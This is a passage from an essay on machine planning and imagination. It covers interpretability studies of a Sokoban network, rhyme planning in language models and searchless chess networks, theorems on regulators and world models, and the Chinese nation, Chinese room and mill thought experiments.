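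Another set of 200 puzzles required foresight. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point straight away but seals the corridor, so the player has to push the box aside, go in and deal with the second box first. The network solved none of these puzzles without extra time, but most of them when given a few waiting steps. In a similar set, the number of waiting steps it needed to solve at least half of the puzzles rose with the length of the corridor, from none for two squares to two for ten squares and three for fourteen. During the wait, the planned path grew backwards from the far end, and the first push changed once the path reached the entrance.

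Bush and colleagues could produce the same effect without the wait. They wrote a single arrow on the entrance square, representing the player stepping into the corridor there. When they made this change in the right layer, the network often pushed the first box aside and solved the puzzle.

### How the connections build a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the connections that produce these plans. They treated each of the network's 96 *channels* (32 in each of three layers) as a grid with one number for each square of the board. In a "box down" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed down. They identified 59 channels that store parts of a path for a box or the player. The network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous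 step, and by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

A small board shows how the channels work together. The squares are A, B and C in the top row, D, E and F in the middle, and G, H and I at the bottom. The box is at A, the target is at I and there is a wall at E. The player has room outside these nine squares to get behind the box. The player can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

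| Stage | "Down" is active at | "Right" is active at |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, F | A, H |
| Both paths extended | A, D, C, F | A, B, G, H |
| One path chosen | A, D | G, H |

At the start, the picture of the board activates both directions at the box. It also activates the last push of each route, because a box pushed down from F or right from H lands on the target. The next set of connections extends these fragments. One copies "down" from A to D, since a box pushed down from A ends up at D. Another copies "right" backwards from H to G. Weaker connections link paths in different directions, so a route can turn a corner. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the paths from growing too far.

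Both routes are now complete, but they require different pushes at A. The "down" and "right" channels each strengthen themselves and suppress the other. As a simplified example, suppose that at each update a channel's new strength is twice its own strength minus the other's, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, the strengths become

0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24, then 1 and 0.

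A tiny advantage is enough to decide between the routes, and the rest of the losing route fades. In the real network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the network's suppressing connections and tested it on a puzzle of this kind, both routes stayed active.

Suppose there is also a wall at H. The path that starts downwards reaches G and turns right, but meets a negative signal at the wall. The connections that extend a path also carry this signal back along it, through G and D to A. There, "down" weakens and "right" becomes the stronger direction. The network has dropped a bad path without a separate backtracking procedure.

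Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a larger board by making the negative signal at a wall positive. The network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They then made the same change in cases, drawn from 512 puzzles, where a planned path had suddenly weakened next to a negative signal. The change kept the path active in 85 per cent of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 49 per cent for channels that store moves in the near future, where negative signals also have other uses.

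Further channels turn the chosen path into a move. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so one channel copies the "box down" path and shifts it up by one square. Others pick out the player's next step from the result.

This account also helped to fix a failure. The network could solve zigzag mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares, but in larger ones its planned paths faded before they connected. A 20% increase in the strength of the connections that maintain and extend the paths let it solve mazes of up to 25 by 25 without further training.

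### Is a readable plan an imagined outcome?

A car that follows a stored list of turns also has a readable plan. Someone could read the list to predict where the car will go, or edit it to send the car somewhere else, but the car does not imagine anything. So reading the network's arrows, or changing them and watching the player follow, is not enough to show imagination.

The corridor puzzles are better evidence. Editing the tenth turn on the car's list doesn't change how the car makes the first nine. In the network, however, an arrow for a later step into the corridor changed what the player did first with the box. The player didn't push it onto the nearby target because that push conflicted with a move it would need to make afterwards.

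A second difference is that the network normally drops a path when its own signals indicate that a box cannot go that way. In the experiment with the walls, it kept the path when an experimenter reversed those signals. The connections that extend the paths also represent where a box would land after each push. They are part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to predict anything about boxes. The network also briefly represents routes that the player never takes, so its arrows are more than a forecast of its own behaviour.

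Each of these steps is only a learned reaction, such as "weaken a path that meets a wall". But together they let the network represent what a push would lead to before the player makes it, which is enough for the reply to the thermostat argument.

It is less clear how well the network compares outcomes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value that it assigned to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The 2025 paper found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, but that mechanism does not measure how good a route is. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route, whose signal arrived more strongly. It normally chooses short routes because they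 take less time to connect. The network is a planner by the definitions used here, but it compares outcomes much more crudely than Drescher's creature, which scores each one.

Although the network is called "model-free", its designers gave it a layout that matches the board, connections between neighbouring squares and several rounds of processing per move. A network with a similar memory but no such layout solved only 74 per cent of the puzzles. With the matching layout, however, the result seems stable, since four more networks that started from different random weights developed the same kinds of channels and connections. In the main network, the pattern of mutual suppression appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary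 network can learn to plan in any environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models raise a similar question because they produce text one short piece at a time. A model that ends a line with a good rhyme may have prepared for it in advance, or may have found a suitable word only when it reached the end of the line.

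*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an influential case that Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal representation of "rabbit" influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers changed this representation, the model wrote a different ending and adjusted the rest of the line to fit.

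Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. They tested this on the Qwen-3 family of open models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to say "accountant" must first say "an". Only models with at least 14 billion adjustable numbers consistently planned this way. Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, much as the arrow in the corridor changed an earlier push. These sentences require planning only one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line towards it.

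Other findings from 2026 are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning, including for rhymes, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion adjustable numbers. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that classifiers could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began, and that this signal was stronger in larger models. Like the arrows before anyone changed them, the signal shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

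*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to change the rhyme in small open models by altering their internal state at the line break. Across 8,640 lines, this had no effect on the rhyme, but the same alterations did change it when made just before the rhyming word. These models apparently choose a rhyme only when they are about to produce it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, so planning a whole line may require a bigger model, or the small models may plan in a way the method could not detect.

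## Lookup tables and chess networks that do not search

Someone could record every move of the Sokoban network in a table. A program that looked up its moves in the table would solve the same puzzles without representing any push in advance. If removing imagination can leave behaviour unchanged, we can reasonably ask whether imagination matters.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's contributions make sense. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line from it. When the judge answers, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The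 machine would pass a conversation test like the one Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's machine is a reactive system whose stored state is the transcript so far. Even so, it would seem to adapt, and nothing the judge could type within the hour would distinguish it from a person. If the judge announced that "yes" would mean "no" from then on, the machine would use the new meaning, because a sensible person would and the programmers listed conversations in which that happens.

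The table would be enormous. Suppose each of the judge's messages has about 50 letters. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, plausible messages of that length. The table needs a reply to every sequence of messages the judge might send. One message requires 10¹⁵ replies, which would fit in a large data centre, but two require 10³⁰ and six require 10⁹⁰. The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The estimate is rough, but even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible options at each turn, the table would need more replies than there are atoms in the visible universe by the 27th message.

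One reply to Block is therefore that nobody will ever encounter his machine. Anything that keeps up a good conversation for an hour must be producing its replies in a way that needs less storage. Stuart Shieber argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that passing the test rules out a table if we may assume that a machine's storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block anticipated the point about size and answered that he was asking what intelligence is, so a merely possible machine is enough. That answer is fair, but it limits what the example can show, because good conversation can be excellent evidence of intelligence even if the two are not the same thing.

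Another reply is that the intelligence lies in whoever filled the table. Block agreed and thought this supported his argument. Every stored line is there because a programmer considered how the conversation might go and what a sensible person would say next. The programmer did the imagining while making the table, as the designer did while making the thermostat.

### Grandmaster chess without search

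Chess is a good place to look for a real system between a lookup table and a planner. It has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, too many for any table to cover, and strong programs have traditionally searched through millions of continuations before each move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict these estimates from about 15 billion examples. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers.

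To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, a grandmaster-level rating on that site. Its rating against other programs was about 2300, and it was weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it.

The program's only input is the current position, so it cannot detect that it is about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In a winning position, many moves score above 99 per cent, and the program may keep switching between them without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish take over when this happened. People often resign in such positions but programs often play on, which may explain part of the gap between the two ratings.

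A later version of the paper is titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The planning is amortised because Stockfish did the searching once, during training, and every later game uses the results. Stockfish's role resembles that of Block's programmers. Unlike Block's machine, however, the network plays well in positions that nobody evaluated for it, so it must have learned something more general than a list.

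Even without search, the program does something like imagining. It predicts a result for each available move and compares the predictions, as Drescher's creature does. But each prediction is a single number that leaves out where the pieces would end up, which matters when the goal changes. In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A program that searches can reuse its search once it has the new rules and a new way of scoring positions. The network would need new training, because its numbers all predict results under the old rules.

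In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers matched the DeepMind network without using search and with about a thirtieth of the computation, mainly by giving their network a better way to represent how squares relate to one another. But search still helps. Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) that it made their models substantially stronger, whether a separate procedure carried it out or the model wrote out the tree of moves itself.

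### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A program with no search procedure might still look ahead inside its neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They took a network from Leela Chess Zero, ran it without the search that the program normally uses, and gave it puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve.

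Suppose the solution to a puzzle is to sacrifice a knight on the square g6. A pawn has to capture it, which opens a line for a rook to give checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer works. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. In many puzzles, the network's preference for the correct first move dropped especially sharply when that square was the destination of the player's next move, h4 in this example. Nothing happens on h4 until two moves later, so the network was apparently using information about a later move to choose the first one.

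They also found parts of the network that carry information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the later move from the network's internal state before either side had moved, and it was right 92 per cent of the time in puzzles where the network rated one line clearly best. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, extended the work and found signs of information about moves up to seven ahead, and about more than one line at a time, though the results varied greatly with the position.

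As with the arrows in Sokoban, the experiments that change the network are stronger evidence than the classifier. But they do not show that the network performs a general search, because the puzzles have forced solutions and the network may recognize a familiar pattern of sacrifice and checkmate as a unit. Leela's network is also different from DeepMind's, whose internals none of these studies examined. Still, the results show that we cannot conclude that a program does not look ahead just because it has no search procedure.

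### Must a good regulator be a model?

A theorem that competence *requires* a model would settle many cases at once, which would be faster than opening up networks one at a time. The best-known candidate is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), by the engineer Roger Conant and Ashby, who built the homeostat. They set out to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. They concluded that making a model is necessary.

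Their setup, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains it, has a system, a regulator that receives an input from the system, and an output that depends on both. Suppose the system is the weather, and it is 0, 10 or 20 degrees outside. The regulator reads the outdoor temperature and chooses how much heat to add, and the output is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the output, which is lower the more predictable the output is. (A regulator that always roasts the room at 35 degrees therefore scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20.)

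To see the core of the proof, suppose a regulator sometimes brings the room to 20 degrees on cold days and sometimes to 15. Over the whole year, the room is at 20 on 60 per cent of days and at 15 on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator brought the room to 20 on more of those cold days, so that the split became 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The best regulator therefore never produces different results in the same weather. It might still alternate between two actions that have the same result, but this is needlessly complex. The simplest of the best regulators takes exactly one action in each kind of weather.

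So the proof gives a regulator whose action is a function of the system's state. It is doubtful whether that function should be called a "model". If one action works in every state, the function may be constant, and the regulator's behaviour then carries no information about the state. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics, because people who make a model normally reconstruct the system's variables. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the paper never clearly states what it shows.

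The theorem does not strictly apply to a household thermostat, because a thermostat senses the output rather than the system. It still looks like a counterexample to the title, since it regulates a room well although nothing in it represents the weather. We can redraw the setup with a separate copy for each moment, so that the room's temperature at one moment affects the switch at the next. But the theorem would then imply only the obvious fact that the switch's position depends on what the thermostat has sensed.

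A thermostat runs the heater for a larger share of the time when it is colder outside, so somebody timing the heater with a stopwatch could work out the outdoor temperature. The thermostat does not use this information, and could not use it to predict what would happen if it behaved differently.

Wentworth proposes a condition under which a regulator would have to build a model. Suppose a robot tours a house in the morning, cannot store everything it sees, and learns only in the afternoon which room to warm and by how much. If the possible requests are varied enough, the best use of its limited memory is to keep whatever the morning's observations reveal about the state of the house, since any of it might matter. The robot needs a model because its memory is small and its later tasks vary. Neither condition applies to a thermostat, because the reading it needs is always available and its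 task never changes.

### Beliefs attributed to a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that does cover the thermostat. In their setup, an agent and an environment affect each other in steps. An observer picks a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the pair never leaves once in it.

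A toy thermostat shows how this leads to a model. Its heater is on or off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and otherwise stays as it is. Starting from "on, 19", the pair goes through

on, 20 → off, 21 → off, 20 → on, 19

and repeats. These four states form a group that the pair never leaves. Virgo and colleagues now let the observer read beliefs from the group. While the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer credits the thermostat with the belief "it is 19 or 20 degrees". While the heater is off, the belief is "it is 20 or 21 degrees".

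These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Someone who believes the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heat should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21, only 21 remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is correct but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of detail, which they treat as forgetting. They prove that an agent can be interpreted this way if and only if it is a good regulator in their sense.

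However, the model depends partly on the observer, who has to decide what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which group of states to use. Another observer may choose differently. The model can also be trivial. The theorem covers even a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that a designer must begin by building a model.

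Their result therefore does not affect premise 3 of the argument against the thermostat, because the beliefs in the example, like those in McCarthy's, concern only the room's current temperature.

### Adapting without practice

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, reach a stronger conclusion by making a stronger assumption, that an agent keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. They prove that such an agent must have learned a causal model, which captures what would happen if someone intervened as well as which things tend to occur together.

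Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to isolate a patient. Isolating an infected patient scores 1 point, isolating a healthy one scores −1, and not isolating scores 0. In ward A, everyone has received a certain drug, and 75 per cent of patients are infected. In ward B, nobody is infected. An outside observer wants to learn the infection rate in ward A from the doctor's decisions.

The observer tells the doctor that a patient comes from ward A with probability *q* and otherwise from ward B, and asks for a decision. Isolating a patient from ward A gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, and isolating one from ward B loses 1. A good doctor isolates the patient when

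0.5*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0,

which means when *q* is more than two-thirds. The observer varies *q*, sees the decision switch at two-thirds, and works backwards to the 75 per cent.

The same method can reveal causes. The observer might compare a ward where a drug has suppressed everyone's fever with one where a drug has induced it. If the doctor's decisions switch at the same point in both wards, the doctor is treating fever as not causing infection. Richens and Everitt show that an observer who asks enough questions of this kind can recover the whole causal structure behind the decision. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

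The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with a very wide range of changes, and the observer must know how the agent values the results. The proof covers only decisions that do not alter the relevant facts. For example, isolating a patient does not alter whether that patient is infected. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction could be lifted. The proof also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a cause has no effect on the value of any decision.

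The theorem's most important condition here is that the agent must get its first attempt right after being told about the change, without practising in the new conditions. Ashby's homeostat and the mouse on the ice pass Kenton and colleagues' test, but both adapt by trial and error.

### Reading a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The agent receives a goal, observes the full state of its environment and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from any given state to any other.

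A hypothetical robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. An experimenter who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a blue button and then open the door *at most r* times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it *more than r* times in ten. The robot must choose a button before its first push.

| *r* | Chance of opening at most *r* times | Chance of opening more than *r* times | Better button |
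|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | blue |

A robot that chooses well switches from red to blue at 7. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without seeing any pushes or looking inside the robot. Repeating this for every state and action yields a complete world model.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to *n* steps with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

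√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that achieves only half the best possible success rate. The maximum error shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal if it can pursue very long goals at all. But it may have learned little about rare events. For something that happens once in a thousand attempts, the maximum error for a perfect agent is about 0.004, several times the event's probability.

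In experiments with a small random environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely. They also proved that the result does not extend to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It can choose to push the door rather than kick it whether pushing works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent, so an observer can't infer from its choices which figure is correct.

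*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. It also gives simpler questions that reveal the same information. Suppose the robot may aim either to open the door several times in a row or to fail once. The probability of a single failure is 0.30, compared with 0.34 for three successes in a row and 0.24 for four. If the robot chooses the successes when it needs three but the failure when it would need four, we can infer that the door opens between 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

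Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case the best strategy, after the first choice, is to wander at random until the required events happen, and the agent can achieve its goal without knowing that it has. This works because the goals refer to the true states and nothing penalizes delay. The theorem might fail if there were a penalty for taking too long, or if the goals were stated in terms of what the agent can observe.

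The larger difficulty is that an agent "contains" a model, in the theorem's sense, if the experimenter can derive the model from the agent's policy. The policy here responds to the agent's goal as well as to what it senses. Any two systems with the same policy therefore contain the same model, however they work inside. The right-hand column of the table above could be written on a strip of paper as "red, red, blue, blue". Anyone who knew the questions could use the strip to estimate roughly how the door behaves, but the strip does not imagine anything. A large enough version of Block's table, filled with good actions for every goal, would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

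Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The theorem shows that a capable agent has the information an internal world model would need, which constrains how anyone could build such an agent. It leaves open whether the information is in a form the agent can consult before it acts.

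### From behaviour to architecture

In *Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?* (2019), Scott Garrabrant asked whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. An agent-like architecture might have separate parts for a world model, for values and for choosing actions, as Drescher's creature does. Garrabrant admitted that neither "agent-like behavior" nor "agent-like architecture" was well defined, and he suspected that the answer was no. He thought that trying to make the claim true would still be useful, because it might show what the terms should mean.

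He did not accept a giant lookup table as an immediate counterexample. Perhaps the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent is to have something with an agent's architecture fill it. Generating a huge number of random tables and keeping the good one does not avoid this, because somebody has to recognize the good one. His longer version of the question is therefore whether agent-like architecture must appear in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Block's machine and the DeepMind chess network are both consistent with a "yes", since people imagined the conversations and Stockfish searched the positions. *E. coli* fits less well, because natural selection shaped its swimming through the deaths of the failures, without first comparing imagined outcomes.

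Later work tries to rule out tables by their size. Alex Altair, in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (2024), suggests looking for a theorem that a policy must have a structure close to an agent's if it does well in many environments and its description is far too short to be a list of responses. The paper outlines a plan for such a theorem but does not prove one. The chess network shows why one is hard to state. It plays very well and is much smaller than any adequate table, but researchers still cannot say how far its workings resemble a search.

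In an online discussion of programs, Harwood sees little of interest in how two programs differ if they give the same output for every conceivable input. He distinguishes these from programs that agree over a large range of inputs but give different outputs outside it because of how they work. Real tests always cover a limited range, so in practice, knowing a system's architecture helps predict what it will do next. In the losing-chess case, a searching program and the network might choose the same moves until the rules changed, and only someone who knew how they worked could predict which would cope with the change.

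One could also judge agency by internal processing instead of behaviour. Kagan and colleagues do this by requiring that a system's past activity change the rule it follows. They argue that inferring agency from behaviour is circular and confuses mimicry with real agency. Behaviour can also hide ability, since the best poker player at the table may lose to bad cards.

By this criterion, Block's machine is not an agent, because it stores the conversation but uses a fixed table. A trained chess network also has a fixed rule, so it is excluded whether or not it looks ahead. The paper lists recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, as examples of Class III, the only class that meets the criterion. Yet the Sokoban network is recurrent, and only its stored state changes during play, not its connections, which would put it in Class II.

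The paper's measurements are also less internal than the proposal suggests. To detect a changing rule, Kagan and colleagues feed a signal into a simulated device and track how the strength, baseline and timing of its output drift, which they measure by comparing inputs with outputs. A table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs would show the same drift until its entries ran out. Telling the table from the device would therefore still require looking inside, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network.

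## Thought experiments against mind from simple parts

A critic can watch the Sokoban network at work and see only arithmetic. Each step can be fully explained by the step before it, with no reference to options, forecasts or reasons. Adding or rewiring units changes which steps occur, but not what kind of steps they are. The critic concludes that no arrangement of reactive parts deliberates, and that the "plan" exists only in the observer's description. Leibniz, Ned Block and John Searle each devised a thought experiment that seems to support this view, though they drew different conclusions.

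### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, a short treatise he began in 1714, the philosopher Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that act on one another, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to composites or machines.

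Leibniz defined "perception" as a state that represents many things within something that is one, and he insisted that it can occur without awareness. A forecast that a push will move a box to a certain square also represents several things together, so if Leibniz is right, a machine can neither imagine nor feel.

Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is not clear how the argument works. Lodge (2014) compares several readings in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*. On Duncan's reading of the *Monadology*, Leibniz relies on our inability to see how shapes and motions could explain a perception. That would be weak by Leibniz's own standard, since he wrote elsewhere that failing to conceive of something does not prove it impossible. Lodge thinks Leibniz more probably meant that perception requires something truly single, whereas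 matter always has parts. Lodge also finds an argument in other texts that perceiving is an activity, while matter is passive and can only receive motion. This version applies most directly to agency, because something purely passive could not originate an action either. But it assumes that matter has only size, shape and motion, and physicists have since added charges and forces.

The argument from unity fits a principle that Leibniz states earlier in the treatise, that whatever is in a composite can come only from its simple ingredients. If this means that a whole lacks whatever its parts lack, it is false. An arch can span a river even though none of its stones does. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of composition. Some such inferences are sound, since a floor with no red tiles is not a red floor, but the inference fails for properties that depend on how the parts are related. Imagination,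 as defined here, is such a property, because an internal state is a forecast only through its connections to the surroundings, to the possible actions and to the choice between them. People dispute whether experience also depends only on relations, and pointing out the fallacy does not settle that question.

Researchers did something close to walking through Leibniz's mill when they traced the Sokoban network's path-building connections. A visitor who watched one multiplication at a time would have missed those connections, but the researchers could see them once they knew which numbers belonged to which square.

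### Block's nation

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. He imagined a billion people in China connected by radio to an artificial body. Satellites display a letter that stands for the system's current state, and each person follows one rule. For example, if the letter is G and input 17 arrives, one person might have to press output button 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the nation reproduces the functional organization of a single human being.

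Block gives each person one square of a table of states and inputs, though retellings often have each person play one neuron. The difference matters for planning because in Block's version the letter G stands for the system's whole mental state at that moment, so nobody could find a forecast inside it or change the forecast without changing the rest. In this respect the nation is more like his lookup table than like a brain.

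The table would also be impossibly large. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that an adequate version needs at least 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ people. A single eye with 100 million receptors, each either on or off, could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, which is about the Churchlands' figure. A nation whose people played neurons would need far fewer people. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so each of a billion people would play 86, and their messages would preserve the connections on which prediction depends.

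Block concludes that there is reason to doubt that the nation has any mental states, and especially that there is anything it is like to be the nation. He therefore thinks functionalists need to give us a reason to believe that it does. He admits that a lump of grey tissue is no more obviously capable of experience than a crowd is, but we know from our own case that brains have experiences.

Block accepts that a mind can consist of smaller minds. In another of his stories, tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveller eats food made of this matter until her own body consists of it. Block believes she would still think and feel pain.

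His doubt hardly bears on agency. He discusses a system in which little men carry out the information processing that psychologists find in people. If one of them stores a sentence-like record, he says, we may have reason to regard the whole system as remembering. He accepts that such a system has beliefs and similar states, and doubts only that it has experiences. So the system could plan a journey for its artificial body even if it felt nothing. Some philosophers reject the doubt about experience. David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that systems with the same detailed organization have the same experiences, though he acknowledges that it is far from universally accepted.

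### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside send in a story and some questions about it, also in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back answers that a Chinese speaker would take for a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, yet he has not understood a word of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

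He holds that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. His argument is therefore compatible with the claim that neurons in the right arrangement can deliberate, but it challenges the claim that a computer program can.

Searle applies his conclusion to every state that is about something, so it covers beliefs, desires and intentions as well as understanding. He imagines his room inside a robot's head. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't intend to move an arm, and he says the robot doesn't either. If he is right, a household robot with a computer for a brain may open a window, but it never does so with the intention of cooling the room.

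Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorize the rules and apply them in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. But a part can have an ability that the whole lacks, as when a ship that cannot fly carries a helicopter that can. Searle's stronger point is that nothing in the memorized system connects the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers.

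This is harder to say about a planner that acts. Suppose Searle worked through the Sokoban network's multiplications by hand. He would not know that the game involved boxes, but the numbers on his paper would still change whenever a wall moved and would still determine the next push. Searle would say that these numbers mean something only to the people who program and use the system. Others would say that a state is about a box if it tracks the box and guides what happens to it. The network can be said to imagine only on the second view.

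Searle also compares a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. However, a simulated calculator still adds. Planning seems more like adding, since a robot can follow a simulated planner's route to a real place, but simulating pain may not produce any pain.

Searle's most relevant variation replaces the rules with water pipes, in which each connection does the job of a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Only the parts change, not their arrangement, and he still finds no understanding. If he is right, arrangement matters only when the parts have suitable powers. He leaves it to future research to discover which materials besides nerve tissue have those powers.

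### Dividing a clever part into stupid ones

Any explanation of how thought could arise from unthinking parts must avoid circularity. Dennett avoids it by replacing the clever little man in the head with teams of progressively stupider ones.

Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) applies the idea to a child stacking blocks. A part of the mind called Builder consists of Begin, Add and End, and Add consists of simpler parts such as Find, Get and Put. Builder only switches on other parts, and none of them can build a tower by itself.

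A planner can be divided in the same way. Suppose one part has to pick the best of four actions. Three simpler parts can do this if each picks the better of two actions. Two of them compare one pair each, and the third compares the winners. A threshold unit can make each comparison by receiving one action's score with a weight of 1 and the other's with a weight of −1, and firing when the total is above zero. A switch could do that job. Prediction can be divided too. In the Sokoban network, connections that copy a signal to the next square do part of the work of predicting where a box will go.

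We can test such an explanation for circularity by checking the tasks it gives to its simplest parts. If one of those parts must still "work out which plan would succeed", the explanation still relies on the little man and is circular. The comparing unit passes this test. Nobody can yet specify the simplest tasks behind most of what human brains do, so for those abilities the method remains a plan for research.

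The philosopher William Lycan adds in *Consciousness* (1987) that there is no single level at which jobs end and mere material begins. A neuron may be a simple component to a psychologist, but to a cell biologist it is an organization of smaller parts with jobs of their own.

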